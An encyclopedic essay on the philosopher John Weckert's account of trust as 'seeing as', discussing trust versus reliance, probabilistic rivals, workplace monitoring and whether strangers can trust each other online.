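# John Weckert on trust online and trust in software agents

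## Trust as seeing someone as trustworthy

John Weckert is an Australian philosopher of computing who explained trust as a kind of "seeing as", in which to trust people is to see them as trustworthy. He completed a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Melbourne in 1985 and a diploma in computer science the same year. He spent most of his career at Charles Sturt University in New South Wales, and the university's profile, *John Weckert*, lists him as emeritus professor. He founded the journal *NanoEthics*. In 2019 the International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave him its Covey Award for senior scholars, and its board spoke of his "deep influence on the ethics of information technology" (Charles Sturt University, 2019).

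Weckert presented the account in *Trust and monitoring in the workplace* (2000), a conference paper given in Rome, and wrote about the workplace again in *Trust, Corruption, and Surveillance in the Electronic Workplace* (2002). "Trust in Cyberspace" is a chapter in Robert Cavalier's collection *The Impact of the Internet on Our Moral Lives* (2005). *Comments on "Trust and New Communication Technologies"* (2010) discusses an article by Charles Ess, a philosopher who writes about digital media. *Trusting Software Agents* (2011) is about programs that act for people with some independence.

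In the abstract of his 2000 paper, Weckert explained trust in terms of "seeing as" and added that it is "perhaps not a moral notion", though closely tied to trustworthiness and to respect for others. The descriptions of his 2005 and 2011 arguments rely on commentators, mainly Ess and Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher of information. The step-by-step version of the account is a reconstruction from the phrase "seeing as" and the wider philosophy of seeing-as, and its examples are not Weckert's.

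### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose a woman goes abroad for a month and gives her neighbour a key so that he can feed her cat. She relies on him, because she leaves without booking a cattery in the expectation that the cat will be fed. She could rely on an automatic feeder in the same way. In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that relying on people hardly differs from relying on a bridge or a clock. To rely on others is to act on a belief about what they are like or what they will do, held with a confidence clearly above 0.5. The washerwomen of Königsberg relied on Immanuel Kant to take his walk at the same hour every day, but Pettit thinks it would be odd to say that they were treating him as trustworthy.

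The woman also trusts her neighbour if she sees him as someone who will look after the cat and leave her letters alone. She is annoyed if the feeder jams, but if the neighbour can't be bothered to feed the cat, he has let her down. Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay on trust shaped much of the later debate, distinguished trust from mere reliance in this way, because people can betray trust, whereas reliance can only end in disappointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with an alarm clock that breaks.

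The neighbour's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make him deserve the key, such as honesty and a decent memory. He has or lacks these qualities whether or not she ever gives him the key. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reviews how several disciplines use the word "trust". It reports that philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude of the trustor (the one who trusts), while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee (the one who is trusted).

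A pet owner can rely on an insured pet-sitting firm she knows nothing about without trusting it, and she can trust a neighbour who is in fact a thief. It is harder to say whether she can trust someone without relying on them. Mirko Tagliaferri (2022), in *Reviewing the Case of Online Interpersonal Trust*, thinks she can't. He imagines someone who trusts a friend to help with a house move but hires a removal firm anyway. If the friend doesn't come, Tagliaferri argues, it would be strange to feel betrayed, so the trust was useless. But the example shows only that betrayal needs reliance. The householder may have hired the firm because there was a piano to move, and may still see the friend as perfectly trustworthy. If trust is a way of seeing someone, the householder can trust the friend without relying on them.

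Ess (2020) reports in *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies* that Weckert, drawing on Baier, added the condition that the trustor chooses whether to trust and the trustee chooses whether to honour that trust. Ess gives the example of a ladder, which cannot choose whether to hold a climber's weight, so the climber only relies on it rather than trusting it.

### Seeing as

The standard example of seeing-as is a line drawing that Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed in the *Philosophical Investigations*. It can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, with two prongs at the side that form either the duck's bill or the rabbit's ears. When viewers switch from seeing the duck to seeing the rabbit, they learn no new fact about the lines, which stay the same, but they relate the parts to each other differently. In 1986, well before he wrote on trust, Weckert published a paper on a related idea, the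 theory-ladenness of observation, which holds that what observers see depends partly on what they already think.

A person's conduct can also be seen in two ways. Suppose a neighbour keeps odd hours, talks little, and once brought round a parcel that the postman had left with him. Someone who sees him as trustworthy thinks he is shy and takes the parcel as a sign that he does right by people. Someone who sees him as untrustworthy thinks he is secretive and used the parcel to get a look at the hallway. Both observers know the same facts, and on the seeing-as account, trusting the neighbour means seeing him in the first way.

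This account would be circular if it explained trust as seeing someone as trustworthy and then defined "trustworthy" as deserving trust. Weckert can avoid the circle by defining trustworthiness without mentioning trust. Kieron O'Hara does so in *Trust from the Enlightenment to the Digital Enlightenment*, where a trustworthy agent is one who does what she claims she will do. Weckert could adopt that definition or a richer one that includes honesty, competence and goodwill.

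Seeing the neighbour as trustworthy is also different from believing that he will probably feed the cat. That belief is about one outcome, and the woman can hold it without trusting him. If her brother has threatened to break the neighbour's windows unless he feeds the cat, she can be 99 per cent sure that he will do it and still not trust him at all. If she sees the man himself as trustworthy, she will also tend to trust him with her letters and the spare room, and to believe his story about the noise on Tuesday.

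Seeing someone as trustworthy also affects what counts as evidence. She comes home to a thin cat. If she trusts him, she sees a cat that has pined for her. If she doesn't, she sees one that has gone hungry, and the odd hours and the parcel begin to look different too. This would explain Weckert's remark, in Charles Sturt University's *Without trust comes surveillance* (2002), that trust once lost is very difficult to regain. When she stops seeing the man as trustworthy, she also sees his past differently, and his old kindnesses stop counting in his favour.

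According to an unsigned summary of "Trust in Cyberspace" on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, which is thin evidence, Weckert thinks trust has cognitive and non-cognitive sides, so one may feel a certain way about another's trustworthiness without believing it. Seeing someone as trustworthy fits that view. It has a cognitive side because the trustor takes the neighbour to be a certain sort of man and could be wrong. Its non-cognitive side is the ease she feels on the plane, which she didn't reason her way into and might still feel despite some doubt.

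Some trust may come before any weighing of evidence. Ess notes that Weckert cites Baier for the idea that trust is something like a default, as it is for a small child in a family. Coliva (2025) goes further in *Hinge trust*. Drawing on Wittgenstein's last notes, she argues that trust in its most basic form is a stance people need before they can form justified beliefs. But her basic trust extends to objects and the senses, where Weckert, according to Ess, would speak of reliance.

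It is less clear how much of this is up to the trustor. Most people can switch from seeing the duck to seeing the rabbit at will, but few can decide to see a known liar as honest. So if the trustor chooses whether to trust, as Ess reports, it is much easier to find that choice in the act of handing over the key and in a willingness to look again than in seeing someone as trustworthy.

Trust involves risk because the trustee also has a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if people were guaranteed to come through, we would not need to trust them, and Tagliaferri adds that a contract which forces the trustee to cooperate makes trust redundant. According to the PaperBackSwap summary, Weckert thought trust indispensable to friendship because it opens a person to risk. On the seeing-as account, the risk is real but the trustor mostly doesn't attend to it. If the woman lies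 awake on her second night abroad working out the odds that the neighbour is reading her bank statements, she still relies on him, but for that night at least she has stopped seeing him as trustworthy.

### Probability and feeling

The Italian sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust in 1988 as a level of subjective probability, the trustor's estimate of how likely another person is to perform a particular action. She makes the estimate before she can check on the action, and when the action affects what she will do herself. The estimate runs from 0 (complete distrust) to 1 (complete trust), and she cooperates once it passes a threshold that varies with the circumstances. A simple way to set the threshold is to compare what she could gain and lose. If she gains G when the trustee performs the action and loses L when he doesn't, cooperating has a positive expected value when the probability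 p is greater than L / (G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, p must be above 0.9.

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), Taddeo compares Gambetta's account of trust as a probabilistic evaluation of trustworthiness with Weckert's account of trust as an agent's attitude. Gambetta's account is attractive because it yields numbers, fits the standard theory of rational choice, and gives people a point at which to stop. The neighbour with the threatened windows, who scores 0.99, is a problem for it. In lecture slides on the evidential view of trust, Andreas Kaminski (2023) explains that "trustworthy" on that view means that the wished-for behaviour is more probable than the alternative. The frightened neighbour would then count as trustworthy, which is hard to accept.

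In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier starts from the fact that people cannot guard everything they care about (her examples are a stamp collection and a rubber tree) and must leave some of it in other hands. For her, trust is dependence on another's goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that someone who takes care of things out of fear or by accident does not meet this condition.

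Karen Jones made the emotional side explicit in 1996. She described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that the thought of someone counting on them will move them to act. She took that optimism to be an emotionally loaded way of seeing the other person. Weckert is therefore much closer to Jones than to Gambetta. But Jones specifies that the trustor sees goodwill, while Weckert's formula leaves open what the trustor sees. This makes his version less informative but lets it cover more cases, such as a customer who sees a bank clerk as trustworthy without supposing any warmth on the clerk's part.

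### A friend accused of theft

Money has gone missing from an office drawer, and a colleague saw Tom leaving late that night with a bag. His friend Anna doesn't believe he took it.

The probability account can explain much of this. Suppose Anna starts with a 1 per cent chance that Tom is a thief, and the late exit is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by four, from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4 per cent. A newcomer to the office who started at 10 per cent would end at about 31 per cent. They disagree because they started with different probabilities, and neither has made a mistake.

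The calculation takes the "four" as given. Anna sees the late exit as Tom doing the month-end accounts again, which he would do whether guilty or innocent, so for her it is barely evidence, while the newcomer sees a man slipping out. Trust determines how a person interprets the event before the arithmetic starts, and here the seeing-as account describes friendship better than its rival does. Anna's reading may even be more accurate, since she knows Tom's habits.

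This is also where the danger lies, because unless Anna really knows something about month-ends, her trust has counted twice, once in the 1 per cent and again in her reading of the clue. Suppose four more clues turn up, each independent of the others and as strong as the first. Someone who takes all five at face value goes from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, while Anna stays at 1 per cent if she finds an innocent explanation for each.

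### Trusting someone you believe to be unreliable

Many cases of this kind involve no real conflict, because people trust each other for some things and not for others. A woman may trust a forgetful friend with a secret but not with a deadline. The hard case is when someone trusts a person to do something while believing that the person won't do it. Ruth lends her brother the rent money. He has gambled away two earlier loans, and she thinks he will probably gamble away this one, but she says that she trusts him to pay the rent.

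On Gambetta's account, her estimate is too low for trust. O'Hara, who defines trust as the belief that someone is trustworthy, would have to agree. On the seeing-as account, she could be telling the truth. A stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and Ruth may still see her brother as the honest boy he was, whatever she has since concluded about him.

But other descriptions also fit her. She may only be hoping. Or she may be doing what Pettit describes, relying on a person openly so that the good opinion this conveys gives him a reason to live up to it. What she does next helps to tell these possibilities apart. If she rings the landlord to arrange a late payment, she is acting on her belief, and the trust is at most a feeling. If she makes no other arrangement, and is hurt when the money goes rather than merely proved right, it is fair to say that she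 trusted him. The account is right to allow for her case, but if trust can differ this much from belief, an observer who knows that someone trusts can infer less about what she will do.

### Blind trust

A cult member sees his leader as trustworthy, and an honest accountant's client sees the accountant as trustworthy. Both of them trust on the seeing-as account, which so far gives no way to distinguish the two cases. Taddeo makes a related complaint about Weckert and Gambetta, that their analyses "focus only on the trustor's beliefs" and so explain trust only in part. She is thinking of other gaps, such as why agents decide to trust and how trust changes their behaviour, but her complaint also applies here, because an account that considers only the trustor's side leaves out the accountant's honesty.

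Weckert's best reply is that a definition of trust should cover both people, because blind trust is still trust. What is wrong with the cult member's trust is a separate question. Weckert left room for it in 2000, when he said that trust is perhaps not a moral notion but that trustworthiness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted person really is trustworthy. If a careful client hires a skilled fraud, the client's trust is justified but not well-grounded.

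Both standards can apply to seeing-as, but the duck-rabbit is then the wrong model, because there is no fact about whether the drawing is really a duck, while there is one about whether the accountant is honest. A better comparison is a walker at dusk who sees a post by the road as a man. Anyone could make that mistake, but if he still sees a man from two metres away, he is at fault. In the same way, trust is misplaced when the trustee is not as the trustor sees him, and it is blind when no evidence would get the trustor to see him differently. Anna's trust is not blind after one clue, but it probably is after five if the fifth innocent story came to her as easily as the first.

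Weckert's account can't settle how many clues it should take to change how Anna sees Tom. Philosophers disagree even about how resilient trust has to be when the evidence turns bad. Lizibeth Fischer (2024), in *Faith, Trust, and Proportionate Resilience*, disputes an earlier finding that faith is necessarily resilient and trust is not. To get a working answer, Weckert would have to borrow from Gambetta and have Anna occasionally ask what someone who had never met Tom would make of the clues. That seems acceptable, since a probability estimate can serve as a check on trust without being what trust consists in. But the check has to stay occasional because, on Baier's view, people who monitor others and leave them no chance to prove themselves may rely on them but do not trust them.

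## Monitoring and the loss of trust

Employers monitor their staff by logging email, recording keystrokes or pointing a camera at a desk. Brinson, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring*, cite a 2019 estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American employers use some form of electronic monitoring. Blackham, Goldenfein and Tham (2025) write in *Being monitored at work?* that Australian employers often monitor workers without their knowledge or consent. In his two workplace papers, Weckert asked how monitoring affects trust.

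### From trust to respect

In the abstract of the 2000 paper, Weckert connected trust with happy workplaces, with respect and with self-respect, and applied all this to the monitoring of employees. Together with his statements from 2002, these claims make an argument, though the numbered order is a reconstruction:

1. It is difficult to have a happy and well-functioning workplace without a high level of trust.
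2. A lack of trust in people indicates a lack of respect for them.
3. It is difficult to have a high level of self-respect without the trust of others.
4. Monitoring inhibits trust.
5. So monitoring has a cost even when it uncovers nothing, and an employer needs a good reason for it.

One argument for trust at work is efficiency. In an August 2002 article for the magazine *Information Age*, Weckert wrote that groups without trust need surveillance, forms and records, which he called "largely unproductive work". An office manager who doesn't trust her staff, for example, has to lock the stationery cupboard, keep a sign-out sheet and have someone check it.

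He added that societies function better the more trust there is, which goes too far. A bank that stopped counting its tills would show more trust but would soon lose money. The efficiency argument also weakens as monitoring gets cheaper. Software can log every message in a firm for very little, so if wasted effort were the only objection to monitoring, employers would have less reason to avoid it now than in 2002.

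The argument from respect doesn't depend on the effects of monitoring, but it is too broad. A surgeon can respect a colleague and still have someone count the swabs, because anyone can lose count. An employer may neither trust nor distrust someone hired the day before, and that isn't disrespectful either. A lack of trust shows disrespect when it puts someone's honesty in doubt without a reason. An employer has such a reason if a cashier has already stolen from the till.

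The seeing-as account suggests how distrust might damage self-respect. If guards search a clerk's bag every evening, she learns that the firm sees her as a possible thief, and after some years she may struggle not to see herself that way. In *Watched but not seen*, Jansen and colleagues (2025) describe a related concern from research on dignity at work, that intensive measurement treats workers only in terms of their economic value. This research defines a worker's dignity as the ability to establish self-worth and self-respect. A firm could treat workers this way without doubting anyone's honesty, so this is a second way that monitoring might damage self-respect. But some people respond to suspicion with resentment, which takes a fair amount of self-respect, so Weckert was right to claim only that self-respect is difficult without trust.

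Secret monitoring causes one of the two harms without the other. An employer who reads workers' email disrespects them from the first message he opens, but they lose no self-respect over it if they don't know he is reading it.

Weckert remarks that trust is perhaps not a moral notion, though trustworthiness and respect are. He gives no reason for this in the abstract, but there are at least two good ones. Burglars can trust each other without earning any moral credit for it. And since people can seldom decide how they see someone, it would be odd to blame a manager for not seeing the new accountant as trustworthy. Though she has no duty to trust him, she does have a duty not to treat him as a suspect without cause, and the moral objection to monitoring rests on that duty.

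### A leak, and a log of all email

Weckert presented his view publicly on 29 October 2002, on a panel in Sydney called "Spy vs Spy". In a statement that Charles Sturt University published that day, he said that surveillance and security measures can destroy trust but are sometimes important for maintaining it, and that people may sometimes think them more important than trust. His rule of thumb was to use them against a known or suspected problem "rather than merely to see what people are doing".

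Suppose an engineering firm with 200 employees loses a contract because one of them sent its tender price to a competitor. Only three people knew the price. The firm could search those three people's email accounts for the week before the bid, or it could log everybody's email from now on and run a program over the log to flag suspicious behaviour.

Suppose that either search flags a guilty person 90 per cent of the time and an innocent person 5 per cent of the time. If there is one leaker among the 200, the log will flag about ten innocent people, and each flagged person has about an 8 per cent chance of being the leaker. If the firm searches only the three, that chance is 90 per cent. The searches are equally accurate, so the difference comes entirely from what the firm knew before it started.

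The narrow search is hard on the three, two of whom are innocent, and probably harder on each of them than the log is on any one of the 200. But the firm can tell them why it is searching, and the search will end. The log continues indefinitely without a specific reason, and it puts 197 people who never saw the tender price under suspicion. In an essay on workplace monitoring, the Prindle Institute (2026) argues that the more onerous an employer's demand, the stronger its justification should be. A leaked price can justify searching a week of three people's email, but it hardly justifies keeping a permanent record of everyone's.

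The example also suggests one way to understand Weckert's remark that surveillance can maintain trust. If the firm does nothing, each of the three will keep wondering about the other two. A search that finds the leaker lets the two innocent colleagues trust each other again.

Weckert's rule has a loophole, because an employer can always suspect something. To be useful, the rule has to require a specific suspicion backed by some evidence. But it would then forbid a nuclear plant to film its control room until something had gone wrong. To justify the filming, Weckert would have to rely on his concession that security sometimes matters more than trust.

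Research gives the rule some support. Kirstie Ball, whose report on monitoring was the subject of the University of St Andrews' *Surveillance during Covid has damaged trust*, warned that employers who collect information without an explicit purpose can create a sense of unfairness and reduce trust. She also described a vicious cycle in which punitive surveillance causes the behaviour it was meant to prevent, as employees try to resist or avoid the monitoring.

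Weckert qualified his rule of thumb by adding that employers should avoid randomly monitoring employees. This warning only repeats the rule if "randomly" means "for no particular reason". It is more debatable if "randomly" means that employees are chosen by lot, since a firm that chooses this way accuses nobody. But staff still can't predict when they will be monitored, and the research reviewed in Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* links continuous or unpredictable monitoring with lower job satisfaction than other kinds.

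### Surveys and a case study

Weckert ended his statement by calling for research on how much surveillance people can stand before it undermines trust. Holland, Cooper and Hecker (2015), in *Electronic monitoring and surveillance in the workplace*, analysed a 2012 survey of 500 randomly sampled Australian employees. After controlling for personal, job and workplace characteristics, they found that electronic monitoring was associated with lower trust in management on average. When they analysed manual and non-manual workers separately, they found this link only among manual workers.

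This supports Weckert's view for the warehouse but not for the office, where most of the email is. Perhaps office workers have enough freedom in the rest of their work not to mind being monitored, or perhaps they already assume that the company can read their messages. The survey also can't show that monitoring caused the distrust, as Holland and colleagues acknowledge, because managers may monitor more where relations with staff are already bad.

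Brinson and colleagues surveyed 633 American workers in January 2023 who worked under both keyboard and camera monitoring. They estimated path coefficients, which show how many standard deviations one measure changes when another rises by one standard deviation, with the other influences in the model held constant. Workers who saw more risk in the monitoring trusted their employer less (−0.47), and those who saw more benefit trusted their employer more (0.47). Workers who trusted their employer more also had a better attitude to monitoring (0.37).

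These figures look stronger than they are. The simple correlation between trust and perceived risk is only −0.16 for keyboard monitoring and −0.10 for cameras. The camera data also look wrong, because the average answers are around 0.5 on a scale that starts at 1. Missing answers were probably recorded as zeros. The correlation of −0.51 between privacy concerns and trust doesn't depend on those questions and is better evidence. But everyone in the sample was monitored, so the survey can't show whether monitoring lowers trust. It suggests that workers under similar monitoring trust their employers more or less depending on how they see it, which is roughly what one would expect from the seeing-as account.

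Both surveys measured how far employees trust their employers, whereas Weckert's points about respect concern how far employers trust their employees. Kayas's *The fragility of trust in digital workplace surveillance* cites a more relevant 2025 study by Flatøy and Lund-Tønnesen, who found that Norwegian employees' sense of whether management trusted them held up relatively well under monitoring. They attribute this partly to Norway's high general level of trust and partly to the possibility that employees saw some of the monitoring as appropriate or as help with their development. So monitoring does not always make employees feel distrusted.

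Kayas studied "Council Delta", a pseudonym for a large British local authority that tracks workflows, attendance and response times through several software systems. The study draws on observation, internal documents, and interviews with 26 managers and 23 employees. In some cases surveillance strengthened trust. One manager saw from the system that an employee had too much work and shared it out, and "that built trust". Another manager used the records to defend a team member against an unfair complaint.

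In other cases, monitoring reduced trust. Employees resented managers who kept checking up on them, judged them on login times without understanding the job, or monitored some teams but not others. The council's talk of trust didn't always help. One employee said that staff were supposedly trusted to manage their own work, "but then everything's tracked".

Some of what the interviewees called trust is closer to reliance. A director praised the system because it records who did what and when, so that "it's not just someone's word anymore". Taking someone's word is a large part of trusting them, so a director who no longer needs to has replaced trust in colleagues with reliance on a record. This fits Weckert's view of surveillance fairly well.

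The overloaded employee is a better counterexample. The manager used the data to show goodwill, and the employee trusted the manager more as a result. Weckert's claim that surveillance inhibits trust therefore needs an exception for monitoring that managers visibly use to help their employees. The study doesn't show how common this exception is, because it covered only one council, Kayas chose the interviewees for their range of roles rather than at random, and more than half of them were managers.

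### Checking as a ground for trust

An employer could reply to Weckert that good trust comes from checking. A manager who has checked a salesman's expense claims for a year and found them honest has a better reason to trust him than a manager who merely likes him. Gambetta treats trust as an estimate of probability, so on his account every clean check should raise the estimate.

How much trust should rise after a check depends on what a dishonest person would do during it. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a storeman is a thief, and that a thief would steal on one day in five if he thought nobody was looking. She watches him for ten days through a camera that he knows about, and he takes nothing. A thief would also have taken nothing with the camera there, so the chance is still 10 per cent. If she had hidden the camera, ten days without a theft would have lowered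 the chance to about 1.2 per cent, because a thief who thought nobody was looking would have only about an 11 per cent chance of going ten days without stealing.

Open monitoring may deter theft, but it reveals little about employees' character. Hidden monitoring reveals more, but employees would find it harder to forgive, and Weckert's rule of thumb excludes it when the employer has no specific suspicion.

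People also judge trustworthiness badly when they monitor others. The management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer, in *Learning Corner With Jeffrey Pfeffer*, describes an experiment by the social psychologist Lloyd Strickland, who randomly assigned participants to supervise one of two subordinates more closely. When they could choose whom to watch in a second task, they picked the same person again. Pfeffer concludes that they had come to think this person less trustworthy only because they had been watching him. Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018), in *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, found the opposite mistake. Across four studies, people behaved strategically while they were monitored, and observers mistook this for trustworthiness.

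A manager can get better evidence by leaving people alone and looking at the results afterwards. A hospital may supervise a new nurse closely for a month before letting her run a shift alone and checking her notes the next morning. Such checks give the hospital grounds to trust her because they leave her free to do the job badly.

Giving people that room may also make them more trustworthy. Cohen (2021), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, quotes a sociologist's summary of research in which supervisors who treated employees as reliable got trustworthy behaviour in return, even when they knew little about the employees' character. If so, an employer who checks employees before trusting them may miss some of the trustworthiness that trusting them first would have produced. Trusting first would be a poor policy where a breach could do serious harm, but most jobs include lower-stakes tasks to start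 with.

Checking also cannot replace trust altogether. In a 2002 Reith Lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that all guarantees are incomplete and that elaborate measures against betrayal also rest on trust. The engineering firm that logs everyone's email, for example, still has to trust whoever reads the log.

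## Whether people can trust each other online

On the internet, people send money and confide secrets to strangers whose real names they may never learn. Around 2000, several philosophers doubted that this could be trust. Turilli, Vaccaro and Taddeo (2010) explain in *The case of on-line trust* that the doubters think trust requires a shared cultural and institutional background and certainty about who the trustee is, and that the internet offers neither. The defenders reply either that trust doesn't require these things or that people can have them online. Turilli and colleagues count Weckert among the defenders because of "Trust in Cyberspace", his chapter in Cavalier's collection.

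### What strangers online can't see

Helen Nissenbaum's *Can Trust be Secured Online?*, which also appeared in a law-review version as *Securing Trust Online* (2001), starts with how people come to trust each other offline. An airline passenger trusts the pilot partly because he is on the plane too, but mainly because he is a pilot and she knows roughly how airlines train pilots and what the law requires of them. People also consider someone's record, signs of character, and whether betrayal in that setting is usually discovered and punished.

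Nissenbaum argues that much of this is missing online. People can hide their identity. She compares identity to a string on which we thread our past dealings with someone. If a buyer can't tell whether today's seller is the one who cheated her last year, that experience doesn't help her decide whether to trust him. Personal characteristics are hidden too, so the owner of a valuable painting may not know whether the bidder is an art dealer or a teenage boy. Roles are also unclear. When Nissenbaum was writing, few people knew what to expect of a bulletin-board moderator or an online casino.

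Missing identity is the most serious of these problems. Hiding personal characteristics is less clearly harmful, since Nissenbaum's list includes age, race and dress, which are poor evidence of honesty. Ess draws on the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, who thought that people fall back on prejudice about those they have never met, and that meeting in person usually breaks it down. People who deal with each other only through a screen miss that chance, but a stranger who shows neither face nor accent also gives them less to be prejudiced about. Nissenbaum says only that online life does not have settled roles yet.

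### Why security doesn't produce trust

Security experts and promoters of e-commerce answered these problems with passwords and firewalls to keep intruders out, digital signatures to prove who people were, and surveillance to catch those who misbehaved. Nissenbaum replies that such measures can make people safe without leading them to trust anyone. Someone locked in a room with a violent psychopath in shackles may feel safe without trusting him. Trust grows when one person takes a risk on another who could betray her and doesn't, and perfect security would remove that risk.

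The American judge Richard Posner, whom Nissenbaum quotes, regards trust as an imperfect substitute for information, so in his view anyone who has the information doesn't need trust. Nissenbaum answers that certainty online would demand too much of people, who would have to give up anonymity, accept constant surveillance and deal only with parties approved in advance.

This is a good argument against total security, but most security is more limited. Encryption that stops a thief from reading a buyer's card number leaves her as exposed to the seller as before. It protects both from third parties, which if anything makes it easier for them to take a risk on each other.

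Nissenbaum's other objection is harder to answer, because it concerns people the firewall lets in. Respectable companies track what their customers do, collect personal details without permission and fill their mailboxes with advertising. Customers who find this out may stop trusting a company even though nobody has broken in. She cites the philosopher Lawrence Becker, who argued that trust can survive a good deal of incompetence as long as people believe the other side means well. The seeing-as account explains why, as it did with the thin cat. A customer who trusts a shop sees a late parcel as a mistake, but she no longer sees it that way once she has caught the shop selling her address.

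### Pettit's argument

Pettit allows that strangers online can rely on each other but denies that they can rationally trust each other. Weckert knew the argument well, since a version of it appears in *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy*, which he edited with Jeroen van den Hoven.

Pettit begins with what trust adds to reliance. A person who trusts someone relies on him openly and expects that his knowing this will give him an extra reason to come through. Two beliefs could make this expectation reasonable. She may believe that he is loyal, virtuous, or prudent enough to see what both of them gain from cooperating over time, which Pettit calls primary trust. Or she may believe only that he will want to keep her good opinion, as Ruth may have believed of her brother. Pettit calls this secondary trust, and it can work even on people who are not especially virtuous.

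Primary trust requires evidence of character, which Pettit sorts into face, frame and file. Face is the evidence from someone's expressions, gestures and bearing. Frame is the evidence from how that person gets on with others, especially those the trustor already knows. File is the record the trustor keeps, mostly without thinking about it, of how the person has behaved over the years. A stranger online has no visible face, and anyone who vouches for the stranger may be just another name on the screen. A file is no use either if the stranger can drop one address and start again under another. Pettit compares internet users to wearers of the ring of Gyges, which makes its owner invisible in Plato's story.

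Secondary trust then fails as well. A show of trust pleases the trustee only if he can take it as a sign of the truster's good opinion of him. But he knows that she has no evidence about his character, and she knows that he knows it, so he will take her for an idiot or a trickster.

Pettit does not apply the claim to friends who already trust each other, who can go on doing so by email. He also sets aside trust between online personas, and grants that someone who acts as an agony aunt on a forum can earn the trust of readers who know her only in that role. He does not rule out that technology will one day supply the evidence that was missing in 2004.

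Victoria McGeer replied to Weckert in the same journal issue with *Developing Trust on the Internet* (2004). She argues that the difficulties of trusting people online also exist offline, and so give no reason to call online trust irrational. This seems right about the difficulties of not seeing people's faces and not having a record of their past conduct, because there is no such record for a door-to-door salesman who leaves town the next morning either. She concedes that people with immature capacities for trust are especially at risk online, but adds that being online may help them develop those capacities.

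### Buying an accordion from a stranger

Suppose a woman finds a second-hand accordion on a website for £400, payable in advance. It is worth £600 to her. The seller is new to the site and she has never heard of him. She pays and writes that she is trusting him to pack it properly.

On Pettit's view, she has nothing to base this on. The photographs show the accordion but not the seller's face, nobody she knows has bought from him, and his account is a month old. When he reads her message, he can't suppose she has formed a high opinion of him, so it gives him no new reason to send the accordion. She can still rely on him. She could gain £200 or lose £400, so by the threshold given earlier for Gambetta's account, the purchase makes sense if the chance of delivery is above two in three. If nine out of ten such sales go through, she can sensibly pay. But she would do the same with any other seller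 on the site, so it is hard to call this trust in him.

On the seeing-as account, whether she trusts him depends on how she sees him. His advertisement mentions a sticking key, and he suggests that she have the bellows looked at. She takes him for a candid man who is fond of his accordion and pays without thinking any more about the odds, which means she trusts him. Another buyer might read the same lines and see a swindler who knows that small faults make an advertisement convincing. Both buyers can form their view of him without seeing his face.

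People can trust each other online in Weckert's sense, because some of them plainly do. This doesn't refute Pettit, who asks whether such trust is rational. The woman may be gullible. To answer him, a defender of online trust has to show that what she noticed is evidence, which depends on how often swindlers write similar things. If honest sellers mention faults twice as often as swindlers do, the advertisement raises her odds that the seller is honest from 9:1 to 18:1, or from 90 per cent to about 95. The increase is small, but the advertisement is still evidence about this particular seller, and Pettit was too quick to say that there can't be any.

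### Anonymity, disembodiment and missing norms

Weckert could also question whether the buyer needs evidence before she trusts the seller. If trust is a default, as Baier thought, she may start out trusting the seller and stop when something looks wrong, whereas Pettit wants grounds for trust from the beginning. Which of them is right probably depends on the place, since trust is a good default in a village shop but not on a site where half the sellers are frauds and sellers can easily take new names.

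Turilli and colleagues do not say whether Weckert thought people could trust each other online without a shared background and a known identity, or thought they could have both online. His account of trust suggests one answer for shared background and another for identity, though the answers that follow are inferences from that account.

Anonymity matters less than it seems to, because a person can hide his legal name and still show what he is like. If the accordion seller has answered beginners' questions on a music forum for five years under the name "bellows", readers can see bellows as trustworthy without knowing who he is, as long as the name stays with the same person.

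People have fewer clues about each other online than in person, but they still have some. Paul de Laat, a Dutch philosopher who replied to Pettit at length in *Trusting Virtual Trust* (2005), lists some that remain in an email, such as the signature, the abbreviations, the typing errors and what the writer says. But he also describes research which found that people who have only a few such clues make too much of them and form an idealised picture of the writer. People may therefore wrongly see someone online as trustworthy both because they have little evidence and because they tend to fill the gaps in that person's favour.

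The lack of shared norms is the obstacle most likely to fade, since norms develop wherever people deal with each other for long enough. De Laat gives the example of open-source programmers, who publish their code for anyone to use and improve. Over about two decades they had developed a common ethic of excellence, licences that stop others from making the code proprietary, and recognised roles for a project's owner, developers and observers. A newcomer therefore knows fairly well what the others expect of her and what she can expect of them.

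### Ratings and guarantees

De Laat's main evidence against Pettit is that people buy expensive things from strangers. In May 2005, bidders on eBay were about to pay $7,700 for a Steinway piano and $21,000 for a Gibson guitar, and buyers normally had to pay before the seller sent anything. De Laat thinks two arrangements made this reasonable.

Reputation systems are one basis for trust online. After each sale on eBay, buyer and seller could give each other +1, 0 or −1 and add a comment. The site published the total, the recent ratings and all the comments, so a buyer who had never dealt with a seller could read about other people's experiences. Some traders had thousands of positive ratings, but de Laat thinks as few as five or ten negative ones might ruin them.

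The other is the use of third parties. An escrow company holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, and a credit-card company may refund a buyer who receives nothing.

Turilli and colleagues add that a reputation needs only a lasting identity, which they call "diachronic", and that others needn't know the physical person who holds it. They imagine two rice traders at the end of the eighteenth century who never meet and trade only by letter. After years of good dealings, the seller ships the rice before he has been paid, and the buyer pays before checking its quality. This is a good answer to the claim that trust requires meeting face to face. It also builds on the exception Pettit made for the agony aunt, since a shop name with ten years of sales behind it is much like a persona that has earned its readers' trust.

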